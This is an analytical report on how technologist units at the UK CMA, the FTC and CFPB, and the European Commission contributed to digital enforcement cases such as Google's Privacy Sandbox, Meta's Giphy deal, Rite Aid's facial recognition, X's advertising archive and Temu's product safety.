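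Later tests found smaller losses for publishers. Google had promised the CMA that it would test Privacy Sandbox, its replacement for cookies, and other companies joined in. In *Can Privacy Technologies Replace Cookies?*, Gu, Johnson and Kobayashi analysed over 200 million advertisements on more than 5,000 publishers' sites. They found that removing third-party cookies cut publishers' revenue by about 35%, according to Boston University's *Should You Accept Internet Cookies?* With Privacy Sandbox switched on, Google (2024) measured losses of 18% to 20% for publishers using its two main services.

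The 35% figure fits the CMA's warning that 70% was probably too high, but it doesn't prove that the CMA's estimate was wrong for 2019, since the later study covered different publishers and a market that had had years to prepare for the loss of cookies. The newer experiments were also limited because they used a small sample of traffic to test a technology that was still changing, as the CMA's *Summary of testing of Google Privacy Sandbox proposals* noted. They too left most users' cookies in place, so they could not show what publishers would earn if cookies disappeared for everyone.

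## What have the units contributed to enforcement cases?

The CMA published its analysis of Google's cookie experiment along with the methods and margins of error, so outsiders can see what the technical work added. This is rarely possible in enforcement cases, because agencies announce what they alleged and what the company will do about it, but usually not who on the case team found what.

### The attribution problem

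The FTC's *Technology is at an Inflection Point* (2025) summarises the agency's technology work from June 2021 to January 2025. It introduces the Office of Technology, then lists dozens of cases without explaining what technologists did in them. Some of the cases began before the office opened in February 2023. The FTC first sued Meta over Instagram and WhatsApp in 2020, and in 2021 it banned SpyFone, which sold an app for secretly monitoring other people's phones, from the surveillance business. Technologists elsewhere in the agency may have worked on both cases, but the list doesn't show whether they did.

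The lists also contain at least one apparent mistake. In a companion list about AI, the FTC (2025) named ten companies that it said it had required to back up their claims about AI. The longer list names the same ten as companies that had to limit how long they kept personal data. One of them is Drizly, an alcohol delivery firm whose case concerned cybersecurity, so the FTC seems to have copied the wrong footnote into the AI list.

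In a 2024 speech, *The Great Doing*, FTC chief technologist Nguyen said that her office tried to address the business models behind harmful conduct, especially when designing remedies, and gave several FTC orders as examples. But she credited the orders to the agency and did not describe her team's part in them.

The table grades the evidence that technologists contributed to each case. "Documented" means someone has described a specific task the technologists did, "plausible" means there is some reason to think they were involved, and "none shown" means the only source is the agency's announcement or list.

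| Case | Evidence about the technologists | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Privacy Sandbox | Hunt describes three staff embedded in the case team | Documented |
| Fake reviews at Google and Amazon | Hunt describes embedded staff who helped choose targets and write demands | Documented |
| Meta's purchase of Giphy | Hunt describes a data scientist's analysis | Documented |
| Meta's use of advertising data | Hunt credits a data scientist with new lines of inquiry | Documented |
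| Rite Aid's facial recognition | Nguyen used the order as an example | Plausible |
| Amazon's Ring and Alexa | Nguyen used the orders as examples, but her office was only three months old at the time | Plausible |
| FTC study of surveillance pricing | The subject was among the office's published research questions | Plausible |
| CFPB work on credit models | Chopra and Meyer describe technologists who assessed lenders' algorithms | Plausible |
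| WeightWatchers | The FTC settled the case 11 months before the office opened | None shown |
| Amazon's pricing algorithms | The case appears in the FTC's list | None shown |

All four documented cases are British and come from one paper by the head of the unit. The CMA's announcements about fake reviews, for example, do not mention technologists. American technologists may have done just as much, but nobody at the FTC published a similar account of their work on particular cases.

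### Google's Privacy Sandbox

The CMA opened this case in January 2021, before Google had removed third-party cookies from Chrome. It was concerned that Google would stop rivals from tracking users while keeping that ability for itself, favour its own advertising services, and give users too little choice over their data. The technologists attended key meetings with Google and worked with economists on a programme to test the replacement tools. Hunt wrote that the technologists sped up the case and made it more robust, but didn't estimate by how much.

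In February 2022 the CMA accepted legally binding commitments from Google that would last up to six years. Google agreed to consult other businesses, avoid favouring its own advertising services in the design, and involve the CMA and the data protection regulator in the work. It also agreed to wait at least 60 days before removing the cookies, so that the CMA could resolve any remaining concerns.

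The main technical finding came from tests in the first half of 2024. The CMA's *Testing of Google's Privacy Sandbox proposals* (2025) describes two designs. In the first, advertising companies used cookies as normal for 1% of Chrome traffic and ignored them for another 7.5%. Competitors outside the test could still use cookies to bid for the same advertising space, so the test might exaggerate the harm. In the second, Google itself switched cookies off for another 1% of traffic and left its new tools on for three-quarters of those browsers.

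Publishers earned around 30% less per advertisement shown without cookies, even with Google's tools available. The CMA also found some evidence that Google's own advertising businesses would lose less than the ones it runs for other websites, which was close to the original concern. The evidence was mixed, because YouTube's losses were within the range that rival advertising firms reported.

By the time the CMA published these results, Google had abandoned the plan. In July 2024 it said it would ask Chrome users whether to keep the cookies, and in April 2025 it dropped that idea too. Google then asked the CMA to release it from the commitments. All fifteen respondents to the CMA's consultation were opposed (CMA, 2025). Some feared that Google would revive the plan once it was no longer being monitored. The CMA replied that it had no evidence that Google intended this, and released Google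 on 17 October 2025.

Google retired many of the tools the same day. Writing for the company in *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*, Chavez (2025) said it had listened to industry feedback. Engadget's *Google has killed Privacy Sandbox* reported that Google was ending the whole initiative and blamed low adoption.

The tests still affected the outcome. The CMA released Google from its commitments partly because it concluded, citing the tests, that the tools as they stood would add little for companies that could still use cookies. It is much harder to say whether the CMA's involvement changed what Google did. The agency credits the commitments with making Google consult other businesses as it developed the tools, but Google then scrapped most of them. Movement for an Open Web, which brought the original complaint, also claimed some of the credit. Its co-founder James Rosewell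 called the decision "a victory for the Open Web" in MediaPost's *Google 'Released' From CMA Privacy Sandbox Commitments*.

Third-party cookies remain in Chrome. That preserves rivals' access to data, but users did not get the privacy improvement Google had promised them.

### Fake reviews at Google and Amazon

According to the CMA's *Online reviews*, the agency began looking at review sites in May 2020 and opened formal cases against Google and Amazon in June 2021. It suspected that both companies were doing too little to detect fake reviews, follow up suspicious patterns and punish the people responsible. Technologists helped decide which review sites to investigate in depth and then joined the case teams.

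The CMA has not published a technical finding on how well Google's or Amazon's detection system worked. Both cases ended in undertakings, which are promises a company makes to settle a consumer case, so no court decided whether either company had broken the law.

In undertakings the CMA announced in January 2025, Google agreed to penalise British businesses that boost their ratings with fake reviews. Google must put warnings on their profiles and stop them from receiving new reviews. Repeat offenders lose all their reviews for at least six months. Google must report to the CMA for three years, after which it can modify these penalties.

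Amazon signed its own undertakings in May 2025. They also cover "catalogue abuse", in which a seller attaches the reviews of a popular product to a different one. The CMA gave the example of headphones with five stars whose reviews are mostly about a phone charger. Amazon can ban sellers for this. It can also ban people who write fake reviews and delete everything they have posted.

The announcements are vaguer about detection, where technologists should be able to contribute most. They refer to "rigorous" and "robust" processes but set no target for the share of fake reviews that either company must catch. The CMA could learn more from Google's reports, but shoppers have no figure that would show whether fake reviews have become rarer. Technologists may have saved time on particular tasks, but the cases still took about five years from the first investigation to the second set of undertakings.

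Both sets of undertakings are in place. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide for itself that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of global turnover. By June 2025 it was checking other review sites to see which needed to do more.

### Meta's purchase of Giphy

A CMA data scientist studied Giphy's data and spent much of his time on the merger. This is the most detailed example of one technologist's work on a case, but it is less clear how much that work affected the decision.

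In the first phase of its review, the CMA considered four ways Facebook's acquisition of Giphy might harm competition. One, described in *Decision to refer unless undertakings accepted*, was that Giphy might add to Facebook's data advantage in advertising. Two of the four remained in the final report, *Completed acquisition by Facebook, Inc (now Meta Platforms, Inc) of Giphy, Inc* (2021). One was that the deal removed a potential competitor, because Giphy had started to sell its own advertising. The other was that Facebook might cut rival apps off from Giphy's images or offer them worse terms.

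Data was still relevant to the second concern, because the CMA considered whether Facebook might make rivals hand over more data about their users in return for access to Giphy. But in its summary, the CMA gave more weight to the simpler facts that animated images keep people on an app and that Giphy's only close competitor belonged to Google. The CMA could probably have reached the same decision without the data scientist's analysis, although his work may have helped it decide how much weight the data concern deserved. Ruling out a weak argument is useful, but published decisions show little of that work.

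The CMA ordered Facebook to sell Giphy in November 2021. Facebook appealed on six grounds and lost on five. On the sixth, which was legal rather than technical, the Competition Appeal Tribunal agreed that the agency should have shown the companies' advisers some confidential evidence from third parties, and sent the case back. According to the CMA's *Summary of Remittal Final Report* (2022), the agency disclosed the material, spent three months reconsidering and ordered the sale again.

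Meta sold Giphy to Shutterstock, a library of stock images, on 23 June 2023, according to the CMA's *Case closure summary* (2023). Associated Press' *Meta sells Giphy for $53M to Shutterstock after UK blocked GIF platform* (2023) put the original purchase at a reported $400 million, so Meta recovered about 13% of what it had paid. The loss shows how serious the remedy was for Meta, but not how much consumers gained. Meta, then called Facebook, had required Giphy to close its advertising business as part of the purchase, so Giphy had already lost its main source of revenue when Meta sold it.

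### Meta's use of advertising data

Companies that run classified advertising sites buy advertisements on Facebook, which competes with them through Facebook Marketplace. The CMA investigated whether Meta was using data from those advertisements to help its own classified and dating services. Hunt praised a machine-learning specialist's work on the case in June 2022, before it was settled.

In November 2023 the CMA accepted commitments from Meta that let competing advertisers opt out of having their data used to improve Marketplace. The agency made no finding that Meta had broken the law. Meta's compliance is difficult to check without technologists, since an advertiser can't see whether its data has reached another team inside the company. The technologists' work on checking compliance may turn out to be more important than anything they did before the settlement.

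### Rite Aid's facial recognition

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition to look for people it suspected of shoplifting. The FTC alleged in December 2023 that the system had wrongly flagged customers, particularly women and people of colour, and that staff had followed, searched or publicly accused some of them. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said it had stopped using the system more than three years earlier.

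According to the complaint, the system produced more than 900 alerts for the same person's image in five days, in over 130 stores from New York to Seattle. Nobody could have been in all those places. An investigator can find a fault like this by counting alerts in the logs, without reading the software's code.

The order banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. Nguyen explained that it also required the company to test and document the accuracy of any such system before using it, and to keep low-quality images out of it. These requirements address the cause of the false matches, and whoever drafted them understood how the software fails. This suggests that technologists helped, but a lawyer who had read the research on facial recognition could also have written them.

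The remedy had little time to work. Rite Aid was already in bankruptcy when it settled, entered bankruptcy again in 2025 and closed its last stores that October.

### Deleting the model as well as the data

When a company trains a model on data it had no right to use, deleting the data leaves the company with most of the benefit, because the model has already learned from it. The FTC therefore began to order companies to delete the models too. In an early case, the agency accused Everalbum, a photo app, of misleading users about facial recognition and keeping photos from closed accounts. The 2021 order required the company to destroy the photos and the models it had developed with them.

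Three later cases concerned children or the home:

- **WeightWatchers.** In March 2022 the FTC alleged that Kurbo, the company's weight-loss app for children, had collected data from children under 13 without their parents' permission. WeightWatchers paid $1.5 million and had to delete the data and any models built from it.
- **Ring.** In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Amazon's home camera company had let staff and contractors watch customers' private videos, and had used videos to train algorithms without proper consent. Ring paid $5.8 million and had to delete the models derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully. The FTC sent refunds to customers in 2024.
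- **Alexa.** In the same month the FTC alleged that Amazon had kept children's voice recordings for too long and misled parents about deletion. Amazon paid $25 million.

The FTC's own accounts differ on whether Amazon had to delete models or algorithms in the Alexa case. The FTC listed it among the cases where companies had to do so, but Nguyen described a remedy in which Amazon had to delete data from inactive accounts and could not train its algorithms on wrongly kept recordings in future. Under that remedy, Amazon could keep a model it had already trained on the recordings.

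The two accounts also differ on other companies. Nguyen counted nearly a dozen deletion orders and named nine companies besides Everalbum. The later list names five, and only Avast, Edmodo, Ring and WeightWatchers appear in both. The later list is incomplete, since it omits Rite Aid, whose order also covered algorithms built from customers' images. An outsider who wanted to check whether companies had complied would first have to read the orders to find out which ones required deletion.

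### Has anyone checked?

A company can more easily prove that it has a file than that it has deleted every copy. To check a deletion, investigators would first need records of which data went into which model. They would then look for copies in backups, on engineers' machines and in other products. They would also have to look for models derived from the original, which remain after it is deleted. Engineers often build a new model by adjusting an old one or by training the new one on the old one's answers.

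Testing the company's current model could help a little. Models sometimes respond more confidently to examples they saw in training, so investigators could compare its responses to the forbidden data with its responses to similar data it had never seen. A clear difference would be grounds for suspicion, but finding none would prove little, since a model can learn from an example without responding to it in a detectably different way.

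The Everalbum order relied mainly on a statement the company had to send the FTC, under penalty of perjury, that it had deleted the models. The threat of prosecution gives executives a good reason to be careful, but an honest executive can still be wrong about what engineers have copied. Neither Nguyen's speech nor the two FTC lists mention any inspection to confirm that a company had deleted its models. FTC staff may have checked privately, but without a published result, the evidence establishes only that the agency ordered the deletions.

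An agency would clearly need technologists for this work. The work also comes after the announcement, when there is less publicity to gain and the case team has moved on.

### Prices, personal data and credit

The FTC and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023 for allegedly maintaining an illegal monopoly. They alleged that Amazon used algorithms to detect and deter sellers who offered lower prices on other sites. The FTC also said that Amazon's Project Nessie software raised prices wherever it predicted that competitors would follow, and earned the company more than $1 billion. Amazon said that the FTC had misdescribed Nessie and that it had stopped using it years before. The court scheduled the trial for February 2027, so these remain allegations. The claim about Nessie depends on what the software predicted and why Amazon used it, which no outside test could establish.

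The FTC's work on surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to set individual prices, was a study rather than a case. In July 2024, with the support of all five commissioners, the agency sent section 6(b) orders to eight companies that supply pricing software, data or advice. On 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration, it published summaries of staff's early findings. These described tools that could use a shopper's location, browsing history or mouse movements to adjust prices and offers. The summaries used invented examples to protect the companies' confidential information, so they showed what the tools could do but not how often any shop had charged someone more.

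Two commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted against the release. They had supported the study but objected that staff had not finished it and that the majority was rushing out partial results because it was about to lose control of the agency. Lina Khan, then the chair, defended the work, saying that Americans deserved to know how companies used their private data to set prices, and urged the FTC to continue it.

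The dissenters had a good point about quality. A section 6(b) study is valuable because the agency can compare evidence from a whole industry, and early summaries lose that advantage. Publishing them also makes it easier for companies to dismiss the finished study as political. But the majority had no guarantee that new leadership would publish anything, and the summaries described a practice that few shoppers knew about. Ferguson became chair that month, and the FTC did return to personalised pricing in 2026.

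The CFPB's work on chatbots was also research. Its 2023 report warned that banks' chatbots could give customers wrong answers or trap them in loops where they couldn't reach a person, but it did not accuse any bank of breaking the law. The bureau also told lenders that year that they must give rejected applicants specific reasons, however complicated their credit models were.

In January 2025 the bureau reported that some credit card lenders were using models with more than a thousand inputs, and that Black and Hispanic applicants fared worse under some of them. Its examiners used free software to search for alternatives and found models that seemed to predict repayment about as well with smaller gaps between groups. This is a better technical finding than most in the US or Europe because it identifies a problem and shows that the lender could have done something about it. But the bureau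 did not name the lenders, so outsiders can't find out whether they changed their models.

### How to measure a unit's value

The size of a market is a poor guide to what a unit has achieved. Hunt estimated that advertisers spend at least $150 billion a year on open display advertising through Chrome, so a small effect on that market would be worth a lot. This explains why the CMA put three technologists on the case, but it doesn't show that they had an effect.

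Comparing cases with and without technologists would be misleading too, because agencies assign technologists to the most difficult digital cases. An agency could avoid this problem by randomly choosing which of several equally needy cases get a technologist. But if technologists raised the share of cases that end in an effective remedy from 50% to 70%, the agency would need about 90 cases in each group to detect the difference with 80% power at the 5% significance level. Hunt's unit could work closely on only two or three cases at a time. If it completed three a year, the experiment would take 30 years.

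A more practical method would be for the team to record, as each case proceeds, when a technologist proposes a question, finds an error or drafts part of a remedy. After the case, a reviewer with access to the confidential file would ask whether the decision relied on that contribution, whether an economist or outside expert could have supplied it for less, and whether the remedy worked. The reviewer should also look at cases the agency dropped, because a technologist who shows early that a suspicion is wrong may save everyone years of work.

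During the pandemic, the CMA received more than 15,000 complaints in its busiest week, far too many for staff to read. The unit built software that picked out the company, the product and the problem in each one. Hunt reports that this led directly to several consumer cases, and that complaints fell significantly after the CMA intervened. The software's role in those cases is a specific contribution that someone could verify from the files. The fall in complaints is weaker evidence, since complaints about cancelled holidays would probably have fallen anyway as travel resumed.

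No audit office appears to have measured what a technologist unit adds to its agency's cases. Britain's National Audit Office reviewed the competition system in 2016, three years before the CMA's unit launched, and the European Court of Auditors examined the Commission's competition work in 2020, a year before the Commission announced its technology team. The CMA estimates how much money its work saves consumers, with a target of ten times what the agency costs, but the estimate covers the whole agency. In France, de Mercey and Ravier reviewed PEReN from outside and praised its work, but they mainly examined how to organise the unit.

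## What has continuous supervision of large platforms in the EU produced?

The CMA and the FTC usually start with a suspicion, whereas the Digital Services Act requires the companies that run the largest platforms and search engines to examine their own risks before anyone accuses them. The European Commission's *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs*, updated on 6 November 2026, covers 28 services, including TikTok, Amazon, Wikipedia and ChatGPT. By early December 2026, the Commission had imposed three fines totalling €870 million and accepted four sets of binding commitments. It had not yet reached a final decision on whether any platform's recommendation algorithm harms its users.

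### A yearly cycle

A company's extra duties begin four months after the Commission tells it that its service is large enough to qualify. The cycle then runs as follows:

1. **Risk assessment.** Each year the company identifies how its service, including its recommendation and advertising systems, could do harm, for example by spreading illegal products or affecting elections.
2. **Mitigation.** The company takes reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks.
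3. **Audit.** An independent auditor checks each year whether the company has complied.
4. **Review.** Commission staff compare the reports with complaints and other evidence, and ask questions. In 2025 they sent more than 80 requests for information, according to the European Commission.
5. **Investigation.** If the Commission suspects a breach, it can open formal proceedings.
6. **Preliminary findings.** The Commission sets out its case. The company can examine the file and reply, and national regulators give their views through the European Board for Digital Services.
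7. **Commitments or a decision.** The Commission can make the company's promises legally binding, or find a breach and impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. After some breaches, the company must also propose an action plan for the Commission to approve.

The yearly reports give investigators a company's own written account of its risks, which they rarely have at the start of an ordinary case. In its decision against X, *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), the European Commission noted that X had admitted in its risk report to some of the dangers of selling "verified" status. X objected that using the reports as evidence would create bad incentives, presumably because companies would write less candid ones. The Commission replied that ignoring the reports would encourage companies to treat the risk assessment as a formality.

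X had a point, because a company that expects its report to be used against it has a reason to be vague. But a vague report can also count against the company. When the Commission fined the online marketplace Temu, it criticized the company partly for relying on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026).

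### Where ECAT's engineers come in

DG Connect, the department that enforces the Act, runs the cases and questions the companies. It also provided the room where X's advisers read the case file. ECAT's engineers can help at several stages, for example by testing a platform before the Commission reaches preliminary findings, or by checking afterwards that the company has made the changes it promised.

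In 2024 Fabbri pointed out that ECAT had a team for algorithm inspections and enforcement, while DG Connect was recruiting its own technology specialists to deal with the platforms' technical teams. The public information did not explain how the two groups would divide the work.

In its decision against X, the Commission credits ECAT with a screenshot of an error message and a sample of X's advertising data. The sample has the same document number as the technical analysis behind the Commission's main tests, so ECAT probably carried out at least some of those tests. This counts as a documented contribution by the standard applied to the British and American cases, though it is harder to tell who decided what to test.

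### X and the 200-second wait

The Act requires the largest platforms to publish a searchable archive of the advertisements they show, so researchers and regulators can look for scams or disinformation. To use X's archive, people had to choose one advertiser, one country and a date range, then wait three minutes and 20 seconds for a file.

The Commission's trials found that X released a report only after the user's browser had asked exactly 100 times, at two-second intervals, whether it was ready. When the testers sent the 100 requests in quick succession, the same report arrived within seconds, so the wait was unnecessary. Asked about the delay, X confirmed that it had designed each report to take 3.334 minutes, whatever its size, and that its engineers monitored this.

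Other tests found missing or unusable data:

- A report on one large advertiser in Germany listed more than 260 advertisements on 7 May 2024. A report for the same period was empty on 13 June, although some of the advertisements were recent enough that X still had to list them.
- A separate file of commercial posts took up 13 gigabytes and had at least 161 million entries. Each entry seemed to appear at least 57 times, so the file held no more than about 3 million different ones.
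- X's instructions for searching the archive through a programming interface led to an error message, even from an account that paid $100 a month.

The Commission also relied on a study by a French researcher, who searched the archive for 250 randomly chosen advertisements that X had shown to 151 users and found only 58% of them. A sample of this size has a margin of error of at least six percentage points either way, but a large share of the advertisements was clearly missing.

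X argued that the Commission had never defined "searchable" or specified how long a delay was acceptable, and that X's independent auditors had found the archive compliant. The argument about missing guidance is somewhat persuasive for the search fields, since three criteria could arguably satisfy a rule that requires "multicriteria queries", but much less persuasive for a delay that X had built in itself.

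In the same decision, the Commission also found X in breach for misleading users with its blue checkmark, which suggested that X had meaningfully checked who an account belonged to, and for obstructing researchers who wanted public data. Fabbri (2026) recounts in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* that X's staff spent an average of only 53 to 79 seconds reviewing each application for verified status, and that X had rejected 95.8% of researchers' applications as of May 2024.

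Fabbri observed that outside researchers could in principle have reproduced most of these results without confidential information. This makes the findings easier to trust, but it also makes the case a poor test of the Commission's powers to examine a system from the inside. Fabbri also questioned why the evidence had to be secret. The public first saw the decision in January 2026, when the Republican-led US House Judiciary Committee released it. The Commission published it months later, according to MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published*.

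### Temu's chargers and baby toys

The main test in the Temu case was of products sold on the platform. According to the European Commission (2026), an independent testing organisation bought goods from Temu on its behalf, and the Commission also used customs data, Temu's risk reports and Temu's answers to questions. Many of the chargers failed basic safety tests. Many of the baby toys posed medium to high safety risks because they contained excessive levels of chemicals or had parts that could come off and suffocate a child.

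A shopping exercise shows that dangerous goods are on sale, but not whether the recommendation system promotes them. The Commission did not have to prove that it does, because the Act requires Temu to investigate its own system and the Commission can fine it for failing to do so. The Commission found that Temu had seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products, and had not properly assessed whether its recommendations and paid influencers might spread them further.

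This makes a breach much easier to prove, but a company might respond by improving its report without changing the system. The Commission therefore also has to enforce the duty to reduce risks. In November 2026, six months after the fine, it issued new preliminary findings that Temu's measures against illegal products were inadequate (*Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*).

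### What the cases have led to

The Commission opened 19 formal proceedings between 2023 and the end of 2025, and at least four more by October 2026. It often settles one part of a case and continues with the rest, so there is no simple count of finished investigations. The table shows the main outcomes and some important cases that are still open.

| Company and subject | Opened | Preliminary findings | Outcome | Time taken |
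|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite | April 2024 | None | Commitments, August 2024 | 3½ months |
| AliExpress, several duties | March 2024 | None | Commitments, June 2025 | 15 months |
| TikTok, advertising archive | February 2024 | May 2025 | Commitments, December 2025 | 21 months |
| X, checkmark, advertising archive and data for researchers | December 2023 | July 2024 | €120 million fine, December 2025 | 24 months |
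| Temu, risk assessment | October 2024 | July 2025 | €200 million fine, May 2026 | 19 months |
| AliExpress, illegal products | March 2024 | June 2025 | €550 million fine, July 2026 | 28 months |
| Meta, reporting illegal content | April 2024 | October 2025 | Commitments, November 2026 | 31 months |
| TikTok, addictive design | February 2024 | February 2026 | Open | – |
| Meta, addictive design | May 2024 | July 2026 | Open | – |
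| TikTok, "rabbit holes" | February 2024 | November 2026 | Open | – |
| Meta, scam advertisements | April 2024 | December 2026 | Open | – |

The quickest case by far concerned TikTok Lite, a version of the app that rewarded people for watching videos. On 22 April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings and said it intended to impose interim measures, which are temporary orders that apply while an investigation continues. TikTok suspended the rewards feature within two days, and in August it promised never to bring it back in the EU. Giving up a new feature was much easier for TikTok than redesigning its main product would have been.

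In June 2025 the Commission made some of AliExpress's promises binding, with a trustee to monitor them, and issued preliminary findings on illegal products the same day. Thirteen months later it fined the company €550 million. AliExpress had failed to check whether it had enough staff to review suspicious products, and its system for detecting illegal goods did not work properly, according to the Commission's announcement, as quoted by datalawgy in *DSA tracker #10*. Traders could get round its checks by putting a product in the wrong category. The Commission went further here than in the first Temu decision because it found how a system had failed in practice. It reduced the fine partly because the Act was still new, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU fines AliExpress €550 million over DSA breaches* (2026). AliExpress said it would appeal.

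On 15 July 2026, more than seven months after fining X and nearly three years after X's duties began, the Commission accepted X's action plan for the archive and researchers' access. X promised to cut the 200-second wait to the technical minimum, add more search filters, provide a working programming interface and give eligible researchers free data. It also agreed to state in its terms that these researchers may scrape public data. Anyone can check the waiting time, but only researchers who apply will learn whether X has become less likely to reject them.

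### Addictive design

The cases opened in 2024 also covered the harder question of whether a platform's design can be harmful even if every video on it is legal. The Commission issued its first preliminary findings on this in February 2026, against TikTok. It objected to features such as infinite scroll, which loads new videos endlessly, and said TikTok's screen-time tools and parental controls did too little. According to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*, the European consumer organisation BEUC welcomed the conclusion that TikTok would have to change its core design.

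In July the Commission reached similar preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram. It said Meta had disregarded information about how long children used the apps at night. It suggested turning off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, and wanted Meta to base recommendations less on what keeps people engaged.

The November findings against TikTok concerned its recommendation algorithm. The Commission said that the more someone watches videos about topics such as sadness or body image, the more such videos TikTok shows them. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials called this the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendation system. TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own risk assessments, so the yearly reports were useful here too.

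These findings are preliminary, and the companies can still contest them. They also require a kind of evidence that the X case did not. Test accounts can show that a feed narrows, although PEReN found this hard to measure on a video platform. To show that the feed makes people watch compulsively, investigators would ideally compare users who have autoplay and infinite scroll with similar users who don't. The companies may have already run such experiments, and the Commission can demand the results, but the Act doesn't expressly allow it to order new ones. The Commission keeps the evidence in open cases confidential, so outsiders can't yet judge how strong these cases are.

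On 3 December 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings on scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), it listed its sources as public evidence, Meta's answers, and complaints passed on by the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators. It also said that the risk had stayed largely the same through Meta's first four yearly reports, which a regulator that examined Meta only in response to complaints could not easily have shown.

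### What it costs, and who pays

Enforcing the Act cost the Commission €46.1 million in 2025. Fees from the platforms covered €42.6 million of this, which paid for the equivalent of about 138 full-time staff and the items below.

| Fee-funded spending in 2025 | € million |
|---|---|
| Staff | 21.15 |
| EU Intellectual Property Office, for expertise on counterfeits and similar risks | 5.00 |
| IT services from other Commission departments | 4.58 |
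| Outside IT experts and agency staff | 3.55 |
| Nine contracts for technical support and expertise | 3.54 |
| Databases, digital tools and equipment | 2.84 |
| ECAT | 1.00 |
| Meetings, travel, training and recruitment | About 0.9 |

The share of the fee-funded total that went to technical work depends on what counts as technical. ECAT received just over 2%, and ECAT and the nine contracts together received about 11%. Adding the IT services, IT experts and tools raises the share to about 36%, but much of that money went on databases and portals that any large regulator needs. None of these figures includes the salaries of DG Connect's own data scientists.

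The payment to ECAT looks small for a centre that had 35 full-time staff in late 2024. A contract agent cost the Commission about €127,000 a year on average, so €1 million would pay for about eight. The Commission's research budget probably covers most of the rest. If so, the fees understate what ECAT's help costs.

The Act requires the Commission to charge these fees. In 2025 it collected €54.8 million to fund its work in 2026, and every company paid on time. This funding is more secure than PEReN's because it doesn't come out of a ministry's budget. But companies can challenge the fees in court, and eleven such cases were under way when the Commission reported in March 2026, three each from Meta and TikTok, two from Google, and one each from Amazon, Zalando and the pornography site Stripchat.

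The Commission also spent much less than planned on its fee-funded work in 2025. It had estimated costs of €58.2 million and was left with a surplus of €15.7 million, or 27%, which it will take into account when it estimates its costs for 2027. About half of the surplus came from staff costs, because recruits arrived late. Money was therefore not the main limit on the Commission's work that year, though a shortage of staff may have been.

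### Too slow and too political?

Zenner and Koomen argue in *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (2026) that EU digital enforcement is fragmented, short of resources and open to political pressure. The Commission proposes, enforces and evaluates laws, while also negotiating trade and security with the governments of countries where many of the companies it supervises are based. EU law requires independence of bodies such as national data protection authorities, but not of the Commission when it enforces digital rules.

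Of the seven outcomes in the table, only the TikTok Lite case took less than a year. The European Commission nonetheless rejects the charge of slowness. In its *Parliamentary question* (2025), Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen replied that it was taking "swift and decisive action" and treating open investigations as a priority.

Companies cause some of the delay by using their legal rights. After the preliminary findings of July 2024, X's advisers spent five days reading the case file and asked for more documents, and the deadline for X's reply moved from 9 August to 26 September. The Commission then took more than 14 months to reach a decision. In February 2025 X asked for prompt feedback, and the Commission answered that it was still investigating. Changes in X's ownership created some extra work that spring, but the Commission had finished its main tests of the archive by June 2024.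 It isn't clear from the decision how much of the wait was due to legal drafting, lack of staff or politics.

The evidence of political interference comes mainly from cases under laws other than the Digital Services Act. According to Zenner and Koomen, the Commission delayed decisions against Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act in 2025, after the United States threatened tariffs. They also write that in early 2026 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen personally ordered the delay of a fine over Google Search that the competition department had already prepared. The same political leaders decide cases under the Digital Services Act.

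The record under the Act could support either side. The Commission fined X despite American hostility to its digital rules, and has since issued several preliminary findings against Meta. But the two largest fines went to Chinese-owned marketplaces, and the only American company fined got the smallest. Three fines are too few to tell whether politics explains this. The number of customers affected might also explain it, as might the fact that it is easier to prove that a toy is unsafe than that a design is addictive.

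Lobbying is another source of pressure. According to Zenner and Koomen, the digital industry spent a record €151 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025. That is more than three times what the Commission spent on enforcing the Act, though the lobbying covered every digital law.

### A separate enforcement body

Zenner and Koomen propose a Digital Enforcement Agency that would investigate and audit the largest platforms and AI model providers, and enforce the law against them. The EU would create it during its 2028–2034 budget period by converting the European Health and Digital Executive Agency and bringing in expertise from the Commission's enforcement teams. Before that, a forum of regulators would share information and methods, as British regulators already do. Fully independent agencies would come later, after changes to the EU treaties.

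The paper compares this plan with six others. The European Data Protection Supervisor's Digital Clearinghouse, which first met in January 2026, would help regulators coordinate but has no power to investigate companies. At the other extreme, the think tank CERRE has proposed a European Digital Agency that could take over the Commission's powers under the Act. CERRE's members include several companies that such an agency would regulate, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

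The main legal obstacle is the 1958 Meroni ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, which allows EU agencies to exercise clearly defined executive powers but not wide discretion that amounts to making policy. A 2014 ruling allows somewhat more discretion if the law sets precise limits. An agency could probably measure how long X's archive takes to respond. It would have weaker legal authority to decide whether TikTok's measures against compulsive use are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", because that involves weighing children's health against a company's freedom to design its product. Political pressure, however, matters most in the decisions that require the most judgment.

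As a compromise, the agency could investigate and publish its technical findings, while the Commission kept the final decision. The Commission could still delay a fine, but the findings would be public. The Robert Schuman Foundation's plan for competition cases would instead leave investigations with the Commission and give decisions to an independent authority. That would make the decisions independent of the Commission, but the Commission could still choose not to investigate.

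Moving the work would also have drawbacks. Commission insiders say that keeping policy and enforcement together helps staff share knowledge, though Zenner and Koomen reply that the teams have struggled to coordinate anyway, for example on deepfakes. A new agency would have to recruit or transfer scarce technologists while large cases were still open. The Commission has already had trouble hiring on time.

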